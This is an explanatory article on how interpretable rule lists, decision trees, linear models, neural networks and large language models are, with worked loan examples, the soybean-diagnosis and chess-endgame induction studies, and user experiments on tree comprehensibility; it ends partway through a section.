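# How interpretable are learned rules, decision trees, neural networks and large language models?

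## What it means to understand a learned model

Interpretability is how well a person can understand why a machine-learning model gives its outputs. A model is a procedure that turns facts about a case into an output, such as a diagnosis or a loan decision. A learned model gets its details from example cases instead of from a programmer. Some learned models are a few lines long and anyone can read them, while others consist of billions of numbers and researchers study them by experiment.

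In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers often called their models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. People also want explanations for different reasons. In an example from the 2018 version of the paper, an applicant who is refused a loan may want to know the reasoning to apply more successfully next time, or to contest a decision based on a false premise.

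A model might be hard to explain because of its type, its size or the breadth of its task. These causes are difficult to separate, since rule lists are usually short and perform one narrow task, while the largest neural networks generate essays, software and mathematical proofs.

### One loan, four models

Suppose a lender knows an applicant's yearly income, existing debt (both in thousands of dollars) and number of missed payments in the past year. These are the input variables. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and one missed payment. Under each of the four models below, which use invented numbers, the lender would lend to this applicant but would refuse if the number of missed payments rose to two.

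The simplest is a rule list, a set of if-then rules in which the first one that applies decides the output:

1. If the applicant missed two or more payments, refuse.
2. If the debt is 20 or less, lend.

If neither rule applies, the lender refuses. A reader can see immediately that income plays no part. However, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody can interpret a rule in an ordered list without the rules above it. Rule 2 alone would give a loan to anyone with a small debt, but because rule 1 comes first, it covers only people with fewer than two missed payments.

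A decision tree arranges its tests in branches. Here the first test is whether the applicant missed two or more payments. If so, the tree tests income next, and the lender lends if income is at least 60 and refuses otherwise. If not, the tree tests debt next, and the lender refuses if debt exceeds 20 and lends otherwise. The three tests and four endings make seven nodes. Each applicant goes through only two of the tests, and a reader can rewrite each path as a rule, such as "if two or more missed payments and income of at least 60, lend".

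A weighted sum, or linear model, has no branches:

score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 1 × missed payments − 0.5

The lender lends if the score is above zero. The applicant above scores 4 − 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For every applicant, one more missed payment lowers the score as much as 10,000 dollars less income or 5,000 dollars more debt. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, argues that people grasp this model differently from a tree. Someone who knows how a weighted sum behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. A reader can't infer a tree's output for one group of applicants from its output for another, so the reader has to see how the tree divides up the whole population.

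The last model is a neural network with two hidden neurons, "hidden" because they sit between the inputs and the output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero:

- neuron A = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 0.5 × missed payments − 1
- neuron B = −0.05 × income + 0.1 × debt + 1 × missed payments + 0.5
- score = 2 × A − B − 0.2

For the same applicant, both neurons come to 0.5 and the score is 0.3, so the lender makes the loan. A second missed payment lowers the score by 2, to −1.7. A third lowers it by only 1, because neuron A is already at zero. The effect of a missed payment therefore depends on the rest of the application. A patient reader can still check every step by hand, and might guess that A stands for capacity to repay and B for signs of trouble.

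### Training, layers and language models

A model's parameters are the numbers in it that training determines. The weighted sum has four and the network has eleven. Training usually starts from past cases with known outputs, an approach called supervised learning. A procedure adjusts the model until its outputs are close to the known ones, and then developers test the model on cases not used in training.

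Räz describes a procedure for learning a common type of tree. It tries every variable and every cut-off, keeps the split that leaves the smallest error, and repeats this within each resulting group. It then prunes branches that add too little accuracy for their size. Training a neural network normally starts from random parameters. The procedure works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes all those changes, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Nobody chooses the final values, and ordinary training does not favor values that a person could interpret.

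Larger networks arrange their neurons in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A large language model is such a network, usually of a design called a transformer, that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It first converts each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates these lists in two steps: attention brings in information from other tokens, with weights that depend on the text, and a block of ordinary neurons processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities, a program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 64 layers and a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens for Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In 48 of those layers, the model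 replaces standard attention with a method that keeps a running summary of the text and takes less computation.

### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a model transparent. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. All four lending models meet this standard. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton argues that the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude.

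Decomposability means that each part of the model, including each input, has an intuitive meaning. A tree can be simulatable without being decomposable. *Interpretability in ML*, an online overview, describes a tree three tests deep that sorts images of digits by the brightness of single pixels. Anyone can follow the tree, but it is not clear why those pixels make good tests. It was also much more accurate than a tree of the same size that used nameable properties such as the number of corners. Even parts with a clear meaning can be misleading. Lipton notes that in a weighted sum, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy. Large networks may be even harder to decompose, because according to the superposition hypothesis they store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them.

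Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Modern deep learning has no such guarantee. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) later changed the term's meaning, applying it to the path from input to output in the finished model. This is a weaker requirement, because the path through any network can be inspected mathematically, even if no person could follow it.

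Based on these distinctions, Lipton warns that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*. They used census records of about 30,000 people to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars. Their ordinary decision trees averaged 5,101 nodes, while a network for the same task had 1,300 connections.

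Jo and colleagues nevertheless rated the tree easier to simulate. They didn't check this with readers, but their judgment has a basis, since a balanced tree of that size would settle any one case in about a dozen tests, while the network needs all 1,300 multiplications every time. Lipton had already suggested two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single output. The tree is harder to simulate than the network by the first measure but much easier by the second. Räz, who treats interpretability as a matter of degree, agrees that only small trees are interpretable and that they become less so as they grow.

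### Transparent models and post hoc explanations

A model is transparent if a person can read its structure as the explanation of its outputs. Otherwise, people can use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. It might be a sentence, an image with part of it highlighted, a list of similar cases, or a simple second model that imitates the first.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of this kind must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the original model would make the original unnecessary. For the lending network, "two or more missed payments means refusal" describes many of the outputs, but an applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 10 and two missed payments scores 0.8 and gets the loan. Guidotti and colleagues call the rate of agreement between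 an explanation and the model its fidelity. Rudin's more serious objection is that even an explanation with high fidelity may not work in the same way as the model. If low earners in the data were mostly young, a rule about age could reproduce most of the network's decisions, even though age is not one of its inputs.

This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a model from the outside. It has less force against research that identifies which parts of a network carry out a task and tests that account by altering those parts. Such research also comes after training and can be wrong, but it examines the computation itself. Lipton gives much the same reason for saying that the line between transparency and post hoc explanation is not absolute. Post hoc methods are also attractive in practice because they leave the original model and its accuracy untouched, but Lipton worries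 that developers may, deliberately or not, optimize explanations to sound plausible.

Rudin's remedy is to build transparent models from the start. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy this loses. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues say there is no evidence of a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, and that most methods predict about equally well on tables of meaningful variables. Jo and colleagues compared models under a fairness requirement and found that the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than their small trees. The two findings are compatible, because the small trees were at most three tests deep and Rudin and colleagues accept that extremely small models usually lose some accuracy.

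In images, sound and text, however, a single pixel or word carries little meaning on its own, and a short model does not help if its inputs mean nothing to the reader. Neural networks have the advantage on such data. Rudin and colleagues question whether anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. They recommend networks with readable intermediate steps for these kinds of data.

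### Explaining one output or the whole model

The refused applicant wants to know about one decision, while a regulator may want to know how the model treats everyone. Guidotti and colleagues call these local and global interpretability, respectively. A short rule list provides both, but some models provide only local interpretability. For example, a nearest-neighbor model gives a new case the most common output among similar past cases. When the data are large, the model as a whole is incomprehensible, but one can explain any single output by pointing to the similar cases that produced it.

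For neural networks, a common approach is to fit a small weighted sum that imitates the model near one input. In the lending network such a sum is exact, within limits. For the original applicant, and for anyone else for whom both neurons are above zero, the score equals

0.25 × income − 0.5 × debt − 2 × missed payments − 2.7

Once neuron A reaches zero, while B stays above it, the formula becomes

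0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt − 1 × missed payments − 0.7

The weight on income is now a fifth of what it was. Someone who took the first formula to describe the whole model would badly overstate how much extra income helps an applicant with a poor record. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that most available explanation methods are at best "locally reliable but globally misleading". It also argues that people who ask why something happened usually want a contrast, such as why they were refused a loan rather than granted one. A local explanation may be enough for that, provided the applicant's circumstances stay close to the case it describes.

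### Secrecy, expertise and the model itself

Rudin calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. If a bank hid the four-number weighted sum above, applicants would understand it no better than a huge network, but disclosing the sum would completely solve that problem.

It would not help an applicant who cannot read a formula. That applicant needs training or an expert's help. Guidotti and colleagues note that specialists may prefer a larger, more detailed model to a smaller one. Few of the methods they surveyed took the user's expertise into account, and none came with a real experiment on how long people need to understand an explanation.

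Some opacity comes from the model itself and remains even when the parameters are public and the reader is an expert. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported that Alibaba released a model's 2.4 trillion parameters in August 2026. Any expert can now inspect all of them, but that is not enough to explain why the model produces a given sentence.

### From three rules to trillions of parameters

The models in the table range from a list that fits on a card to a model released by Alibaba. The models in the rows from Jo and colleagues all sort 1,000 people in a German dataset into good and bad credit risks. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability, while a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100. The transformer adds numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock face with 113 hours. The dimensions in *Progress measures for grokking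 via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) imply that it has about 227,000 parameters. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) gives 220,000 for a very similar network.

| Model | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list for predicting re-arrest | 3 rules | Rudin |
| Decision tree, two tests deep | 7 nodes | Jo and colleagues |
| Logistic regression | 20 weights | Jo and colleagues |
| Ordinary decision tree | 329 nodes | Jo and colleagues |
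| Network with 100 hidden neurons | 2,100 connections | Jo and colleagues |
| Random forest | 17,956 nodes | Jo and colleagues |
| One-layer transformer for clock addition | about 227,000 parameters | *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion parameters | Raschka |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion parameters | *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* |

The column of sizes uses different units, which can't be converted into one another. A test in a tree is a complete statement, such as "debt exceeds 20", and affects only the cases that reach it. A parameter in a network is one factor in a long calculation. It usually affects many outputs and means little without the parameters around it. So although the lending tree has seven nodes and the lending network has eight connections, they are not equally easy to read.

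Jo and colleagues tried to compare all models by decision complexity, the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction. They count every node in a tree, although a single prediction uses only one path, and every connection in a network. Which model is more complex depends on the data. On the German records, the ordinary tree is much smaller than the network, at 329 against 2,100. On the census records, the tree is almost four times as large as the network. The census tree is larger than the German one because it had to fit thirty times as many people, and the census network is smaller because it had fewer input variables. Theorists ask how quickly the work of computing an explanation grows as a model of a given type gets larger, rather than counting its parts.

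## Rules and trees learned from examples: soybean diseases and a chess endgame

Around 1980, many practical AI programs were expert systems, collections of if-then rules that imitated a specialist. Programmers obtained the rules by interviewing the specialist, which was slow. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, reports that developers considered one working rule per person per day adequate progress. Most experts cannot describe how they make good decisions, but they can supply good examples, as they do when they train an apprentice.

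Researchers therefore wrote programs that learned rules or decision trees from examples. Some of the results made sense to specialists. Others were correct but baffling, even though they were written in a form anyone can read.

### How AQ learns a rule

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky of the University of Illinois compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. Plant pathologists supplied one set by describing how they diagnose the diseases. A program called AQ learned the other from cases that pathologists had diagnosed. According to a later data user's notes, which Bloedorn (1992) forwarded in *Soybean data explanation*, the study covered 15 diseases and used 290 cases for learning and 340 for testing. Each case had 35 input variables, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves.

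AQ learns a rule for one disease at a time. Plants with that disease are the positive examples, and plants with any other disease are the negative examples. Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, describe the steps in a plain version of the program:

1. Pick a positive example that the rule does not yet cover.
2. Begin with a description that has no conditions and therefore fits every plant.
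3. Find a negative example that fits the description. Add a condition that the chosen positive example meets and this negative example does not.
4. Repeat step 3 until no negative example fits.
5. Add the finished description to the rule as one alternative, set aside the positive examples that fit it, and return to step 1. Stop when no positive examples remain.

Suppose the disease is purple seed stain, and the chosen plant has normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. One plant with another disease has normal leaves and normal seeds. To exclude it, AQ adds the condition that the seeds are abnormal. A second plant has abnormal seeds that are too small, so AQ also requires normal seed size. A third has abnormal leaves, so AQ requires normal leaves.

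Often several conditions would exclude the same negative example, so AQ develops several candidate descriptions in parallel, discards the worst when there are too many, and keeps the best at the end. The user decides what "best" means. In Clark and Niblett's version, the best description is the one that fits the most positive examples, and if two are tied, the program chooses the one with fewer conditions. A person therefore builds the preference for short rules into the program.

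Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, print the rule that the program learned for purple seed stain. In words, it gives that diagnosis if either of these descriptions fits:

- The leaves are normal, and the seeds are abnormal but of normal size.
- The plants have normal height and density, rainfall is normal or higher, the damage is minor, the leaf spots have no yellow halos, and the seeds are abnormal and discolored but of normal size.

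Anyone who knows the vocabulary can read this. But the first description leaves out discoloration, the symptom that gives the disease its name, because AQ adds only the conditions needed to separate one disease from the others in its examples. If a disease missing from those examples also damaged seeds without affecting their size or the leaves, the rule would match both. Michalski and colleagues illustrate their notation with a description of the same disease that is closer to what a person would expect. In it, the disease occurs in September or October, and the seeds are abnormal and purple.

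### The learned rules against the experts' rules

For each of the 340 test cases, the program could list several diagnoses in order of confidence. With the learned rules, its first choice was correct in 97.6 percent of cases, against 71.8 percent with the experts' rules. The correct disease appeared somewhere on the list in 100 percent of cases with the learned rules and 96.9 percent with the experts' rules. The learned rules also produced slightly shorter lists, averaging 2.64 diagnoses instead of 2.90.

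Pathologists had supplied the diagnoses that AQ learned from. Rules learned from experts' decisions therefore reproduced such decisions better than the experts' own account of how they make them. This fits Shapiro's observation about experts, and it is a reason to be careful about judging a machine's explanation against a person's.

The comparison also depended on how the program scored partial matches. For the learned rules, it took the share of conditions that a plant met in each description and combined the two shares, a and b, as a + b − ab. A plant that fits the second description above except for low rainfall meets seven of its eight conditions. Because its leaves have spots, it meets only two of the three conditions in the first description. Its combined score is 0.875 + 0.667 − 0.583 = 0.96. The program required a score of 0.8, so it would list purple seed stain even though the plant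 fits neither description. Someone who read the rule as an ordinary if-then statement would predict the wrong output.

The experts' rules used a different scoring method and a threshold of 0.65, and the researchers chose the settings for both sets of rules by experiment. The experts also needed a richer language. For powdery mildew, they distinguished essential signs, such as mildew on the upper surface of the leaf, from supporting ones, such as dry weather. The essential signs counted for 80 percent of the score. For downy mildew, they wanted to say that the seeds should be moldy in September or October but do not matter in other months. Michalski and colleagues note that rules in AQ's either-or form could express all this, but might be very long and look nothing like what the experts said.

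Uhrik (1982), in *PLANT/ds Revisited*, criticized the scoring from another direction, arguing that the program handled missing information badly with both sets of rules.

Partial matching also allows much shorter rules. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986), in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, tested a later version of AQ on three medical tasks. For each diagnosis, they kept only the description that fit the most training cases, and assigned any patient who fit none of these descriptions to the closest one. For diagnoses based on images of the lymphatic system, this cut the number of conditions from 37 to 10, while accuracy went from 81 to 82 percent. For predicting whether breast cancer would return, the number fell from 160 to 7 and accuracy rose slightly, to 68 percent, compared with 64 percent for five specialists. But for locating a primary tumor among 22 possible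 sites, accuracy fell from 39 to 29 percent. Even where shortening succeeded, a reader must understand the matching procedure as well as the remaining conditions, because it makes some of the distinctions that the deleted conditions used to make.

### Doubts about the soybean data

Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, later found contradictions in the public copy of the soybean data. The notes that Bloedorn forwarded list 144 test cases in which the stem was recorded as both normal and fallen over, and 39 in which a stem canker was recorded as absent but given a color. Edwards tried to apply some of the experts' rules by hand and could not reproduce the published results, even for a simple rule such as the one for brown stem rot.

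These problems may not affect the original study. Michalski's group sent Edwards another file that differed from the public one, and Edwards concluded that someone had probably swapped the codes for "yes" and "no" in the column about fallen stems. In Edwards's own tests, correcting the contradictions raised the average share of cases identified correctly only from 82.9 to 83.0 percent. But the failure to reproduce the results by hand remained unexplained, so the exact size of the learned rules' advantage is uncertain.

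Edwards also noticed that the experts' rule for phyllosticta leaf spot required normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or low rainfall. The public data matched the learned rule, and the file from Michalski's group matched the experts' rule. Edwards could not determine which was wrong, but a reader could find the conflict by comparing two lines of text. In two neural networks trained on the two files, the same disagreement would have been hidden among the parameters.

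### Michalski's and Michie's standards

Gaines reports in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* that the expert understood some of the soybean rules and decided to use them in teaching, but adds that this rarely happened in later projects. Shapiro calls the rules' transparency "reasonable, although not ideal". Both are impressions, and neither measures what readers understood.

In 1983 Michalski turned the aim into a general requirement, the comprehensibility postulate. It requires the results of machine learning to resemble, in meaning and structure, the descriptions a human expert might produce from the same cases. Each component should be a single "chunk" of information that a person can put directly into ordinary language. The components of the rule for purple seed stain easily meet this requirement, but it is less clear that an expert would have produced anything like the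 rule's first description.

Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, proposed a standard based on the reader. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out the three levels that Michie defined in 1988:

- **Weak:** the program's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- **Strong:** the program also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules.
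- **Ultra-strong:** the program also makes the user understand what it has learned, so that user and program together perform better than a user who studied only the training data.

A model can be simulatable in Lipton's sense but not ultra-strong, because a person may be able to carry out every step without learning anything about the subject. The soybean rules were clearly strong, and their use in teaching suggests that some were ultra-strong. Experiments can test whether rules meet Michie's definition of ultra-strong, but researchers did not demonstrate ultra-strong learning until 2018, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

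### How ID3 grows a tree

AQ builds its rules one description at a time. ID3, a program that J. R. Quinlan published in 1979, builds a whole decision tree from the top down. At each point it chooses the test that most reduces entropy, a measure of how mixed a group of examples is. If a share p of the group has one output and a share q has the other, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

Entropy is 0 when every example in the group has the same output and 1 when the group is evenly split.

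Shapiro illustrates ID3 with the decision to use an umbrella. The weather is wet, dry or blustery, and the person may or may not be sheltered and may or may not already be soaked. That makes 12 combinations. An umbrella is useful in only one of them, when the weather is wet and the person is neither sheltered nor soaked. If each combination appears once in the data, the entropy at the start is

−(1/12) log₂(1/12) − (11/12) log₂(11/12) = 0.41

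ID3 then works out the average entropy that each possible first test would leave, giving larger groups more weight.

| First test | Combinations where an umbrella is useful | Average entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Wet: 1 of 4. Dry: 0 of 4. Blustery: 0 of 4 | 0.27 |
| Sheltered | No: 1 of 6. Yes: 0 of 6 | 0.33 |
| Soaked | No: 1 of 6. Yes: 0 of 6 | 0.33 |

The weather test leaves the least entropy. Its dry and blustery groups need no further tests. The wet group has an entropy of 0.81 and contains a third of the combinations, so the average entropy is 0.27. Testing the wet group for shelter or for being soaked would work equally well, since either test would reduce its entropy from 0.81 to 0.5. The program breaks the tie by taking the variable that comes first in its list, which is shelter. The finished tree tests the weather, then shelter if it is wet, then whether an unsheltered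 person is soaked.

Counting errors could not have guided this choice. "Don't use the umbrella" is the best single answer for every group in the table, so each of the three first tests leaves exactly one error. Entropy, however, falls after the weather test, because the one exception is now among 4 combinations instead of 12.

For large collections of examples, Quinlan added a procedure called windowing. ID3 picks a random sample, the window, and grows a tree from it. It then tests the tree on all the other examples, adds some of the ones the tree gets wrong to the window, and grows a new tree. It repeats this until the tree makes no errors. This can fail if two examples have the same input values but different outputs. Someone then has to correct an example or supply a better variable. If the procedure succeeds and the examples include every possible case, the tree is certain to be correct.

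Chess endgames have few enough pieces to allow this kind of certainty, but a tree that ID3 learned from the complete set of positions in one endgame became a well-known failure of interpretability. Michie reported that the tree was correct and efficient, but that chess experts could make no sense of it and found it "just a total blackout". Gaines quotes this account from Quinlan, who attributes it to Michie, and the quotation omits the number of experts and the size of the tree. Michie and Quinlan both concluded that such a structure does not count as knowledge. In Michie's later terms, ID3 had met the strong criterion but not the ultra-strong one.

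### Dividing the problem into nine parts

Shapiro's thesis, which grew out of one of Michie's projects at Edinburgh, was an attempt to prevent such blackouts. The concern was practical as well as scientific. The thesis recounts how productivity at a Dutch steel mill dropped in 1975 after the company installed an automated control system. The operators did not fully understand the control programs, so they waited until something had clearly gone wrong and intervened too late.

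Shapiro's main test was an endgame in which White has a king and a pawn, Black has a king and a rook, and it is White's turn. The pawn is on a7, one step from becoming a queen. The model has to classify each position by whether White can force a win. White can do so in 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. Shapiro knew of no written rules for this endgame, and the chess masters he consulted did not believe people could write a complete set unaided.

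The goal was a rule that was complete, correct and "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand it and check it mentally on any position. Being able to check a rule mentally is close to what Lipton later called simulatability. Shapiro expected ordinary ID3 to produce rules that were complete but not brain-compatible.

His method, structured induction, adds a step in which people divide up the problem. An expert first names the facts that matter most for the main question. If a programmer can write code to compute a fact, it becomes an input variable. If it is too complicated, it becomes a subproblem, and the expert names the facts that matter for it. The expert continues until a programmer can code all the remaining facts. Learning then starts with the lowest subproblems. The expert supplies examples, ID3 learns a small tree for each subproblem, and the expert adds examples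 until the tree is satisfactory. Each solved subproblem gets a name and becomes an input variable for the tree above it.

The chess endgame needed nine trees, including the one for the main question. That top tree amounts to the following. White wins if White can safely capture the rook. Otherwise, White wins unless at least one of these is true:

- a black piece controls the square where the pawn would become a queen
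- the white king is in stalemate
- Black has a good delayed skewer, an attack along a line that forces the king to move and exposes the piece behind it
- Black has some other simple way to delay the new queen

The last two items are subproblems, each with its own tree. For example, the skewer tree returns "yes" if either the kings stand in a certain pattern or five other conditions all hold.

Shapiro limited each tree to about seven input variables, and each variable to what a programmer could compute in less than a screenful of code. The top tree and the skewer tree are also linear, meaning that each test except the last has one branch that gives an answer and another that leads to the next test. A linear tree is equivalent to a rule list, so a reader can read it from top to bottom without keeping track of several branches. Gaines counts 122 nodes across the nine trees.

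### Examples and errors

There are 36 input variables, 35 with two possible values and one with three. The 209,718 positions produce only 3,196 different combinations of these values. Ordinary ID3 with a window needed 175 of these combinations as examples to learn a complete and correct tree, and structured induction needed fewer.

More cases do not always require more examples. Shapiro also studied the simpler endgame of king and pawn against king, which has 83,622 positions and 2,412 combinations. Ordinary ID3 needed 304 examples for it. The endgame with the rook has two and a half times as many positions but needed little more than half as many examples, presumably because its variables separated wins from other outcomes more cleanly.

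The rook endgame also tested whether people could build a correct model without access to the answers. Shapiro and two graduate students at the University of Illinois, Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, built the first version and worked on it until they could find no more mistakes. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish chess champion, then tried to find faults in it. He supplied 263 positions, including 39 duplicates, in groups of about ninety, and exposed 23 faults that the first team had missed.

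Shapiro compared the trees with a database of all the legal positions only after these corrections. A program builds such a database by working backwards, marking first the positions that White wins immediately, then those from which White can move to a marked position, then those in which every black move leads to a win for White. It repeats the last two steps until it finds no new positions to mark. After learning from 325 examples supplied by people, the trees were wrong on 15 of the 209,718 positions, or about one in 14,000. Correcting these errors took two hours. Similarly subtle errors had previously taken about twenty times as long to correct, and Shapiro credits the improvement to a feature that prints the trees' reasoning.

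Comparing the two independent models, one of them readable, also revealed a mistake in the database. In one position, the pawn can capture the rook and become a queen or a rook, but this leaves Black without a legal move, so the game is a draw by stalemate. The database builders had assumed that White could always avoid such a draw and had entered the position as a win.

The method was not always so accurate. R. Reinke, a student at Illinois, used the same tools on the version of the endgame with the pawn on b7, again without a database. The resulting trees were presumably just as easy to read, but they agreed with the later database on only 94.8 percent of positions.

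### Turning a path into sentences

The printing facility, called self-commenting, was based on a proposal by Michie. The expert writes a question and its possible answers for every input variable and subproblem. As the trees evaluate a position, the program prints the question for each test it reaches, then the answer. An expert who disagrees with the output can immediately see which test gave the wrong result.

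For one position that White cannot win, this produces 19 questions, some nested several levels deep. The answer to the opening question, whether White wins, comes last. Shapiro therefore tried a second format, which begins with the facts and works towards the conclusion in statements of the form "seeing that ... it follows that ...". A third format also leaves out tests that did not affect the outcome. Theorists later studied how often the path through a tree contains such redundant tests.

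In the third format, the explanation of this position is short and starts from four facts: the black king controls a key square, the new queen does not attack that king, the king is not in the way, and the white king is on the edge of the board. Black therefore threatens a double attack and can delay the new queen, so White does not win. Black's rook can move to a square where its king protects it and where it attacks the white king and the new queen at once. A chess player would explain the position in much the same way.

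Kopec preferred the third format to the second and the second to the first. He was only one master, and he had helped to correct the trees, so his preference is weak evidence of what other readers would prefer. Shapiro also points out that a reader with a slightly different rule in mind might want some of the omitted tests. All three formats are faithful in one important respect, because the program generates them from the tests it actually carried out. But the expert wrote their wording, which would mislead readers if the code for a variable did not compute the answer to its question.

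### The same endgame without the experts' subproblems

In 1995, Gaines questioned whether people needed to divide up the endgame. He found even the nine small trees fairly difficult to understand, and the combined tree incomprehensible. The problem might be the tree format itself, which can't express "either A or B" directly and often has to repeat the same tests on several branches.

Gaines's alternative was a set of rules with exceptions. Such a model consists of a default answer and the conditions that change it, and these exceptions can have exceptions of their own. He first tried it on a simple endgame with a rook against a knight, which has 647 cases. Quinlan's later program C4.5 turns the tree for this endgame into 15 separate rules. Gaines's model can be written as one long sentence: the game is safe unless the black king, the rook and the knight are in line, the rook attacks both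 of the others, and the pieces stand at certain distances from one another. The default answer is right in 613 cases, and the exception covers the other 34.

Gaines then gave the 3,196 combinations from Shapiro's endgame to Induct, a program that learns rules with exceptions. Induct received the 36 input variables but no information about the subproblems. For comparison, Gaines also rewrote the experts' solution as rules with exceptions. The main parts of the two models were very similar. In both, White wins by default, and most of the exceptions group the same variables as the experts had.

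Induct's model and the experts' solution differed mostly in small ways. Induct did not use the variable for stalemate. The experts' solution relied on it for 47 combinations, but other conditions already covered 45 of these. Induct also added to the skewer rule that the white king must not be in check, which Gaines thinks the experts had probably intended. The two models differed more on 53 rare combinations, and Gaines wanted chess experts to examine these in detail.

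In 1987, Stephen Muggleton's program Duce had learned a much larger model from the same data, with a person guiding it. It produced 13 subproblems and 553 rules, which Gaines estimated to be at least ten times the size of either of his versions, although all of these models give correct answers for the endgame.

Gaines did not ask chess players to read or use the new rules, so his claim that people can understand them rests on their small size and their similarity to the experts' solution. He also acknowledged that Induct's input variables still contained the experts' knowledge, and suggested that this knowledge lay mainly in the variables rather than in the division into subproblems. A variable about skewers is relevant only to the question of skewers, so a list of good variables already implies much of the structure.

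These variables matter more than they may seem to. Because the pawn is always on a7, the squares of the two kings and the rook are enough to describe any position. The programs instead received the answers to 36 questions that people had chosen. Computing each answer took up to a screenful of code, and the total of 122 nodes does not include this code. Chess players can ignore it because they already know what it means to capture a rook safely, but someone who does not play chess can follow every branch of the trees without understanding why White wins.

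Meaningful variables were not enough, however. Quinlan's chess trees from this period also used variables that experts had suggested, so the people who experienced Michie's blackout may well have understood every test. But the tests were not arranged in a way that resembled how they thought about the game. Shapiro obtained such an arrangement by asking experts to divide up the problem, and Gaines did so by replacing the tree with a form that needs less repetition.

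## How large a tree or rule list people can follow

Only a few experts had judged the soybean rules and the chess trees, and they gave their impressions. Later researchers gave rules, trees and small linear models to larger groups and measured what people could do with them. People could usually answer simple questions about a tree of up to 20 nodes or a set of ten rules. But they did not always find the simplest rules the most convincing, and seeing how a model worked sometimes made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

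### Tables, trees and rules

In an early experiment, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, 2011) gave business students credit-scoring models in the form of trees, rules or decision tables, which are grids that list the output for each combination of conditions. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were fastest, most accurate and most confident with tables in which every case matches exactly one entry. Larger models made them slower, less accurate and less confident, although the effect was weaker in parts of the experiment.

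### Path length and number of leaves

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested which properties of a tree slow readers down. The participants were 69 computing researchers, staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia, 52 of whom completed every task. Participants answered questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, which needs only school biology. The trees had 4 to 20 nodes, including 3 to 11 leaves, the end nodes that give an output.

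| Task | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Say which facts would have to change for the animal to fall into another class | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
| Find an unusual property within a class, such as birds that do not fly | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

Having to read further down the tree to find the answer slowed people most. The number of leaves mattered less, but the difference between the two effects was smaller for the last two tasks, which require reading more of the tree. This fits Lipton's suggestion that the work needed for one output and the size of the whole model are separate measures. A refused applicant may cope with a large tree if the relevant path is short, while a regulator has to follow all of it. When participants rated whole trees, their average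 ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves.

On a scale where 3 meant "much more comprehensible", participants gave a tree with 4 leaves an average advantage of 1.92 over one with 10. They also gave a tree with meaningful names an advantage of 1.54 over the same tree with meaningless ones. Experience helped most with the hardest task, where data-mining experts answered 89 percent of questions correctly and students 64 percent.

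### Extra lines and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared several kinds of complexity in rule sets. They recruited 900 people online and analyzed the answers of the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. The rules covered which meals or medicines suit imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong.

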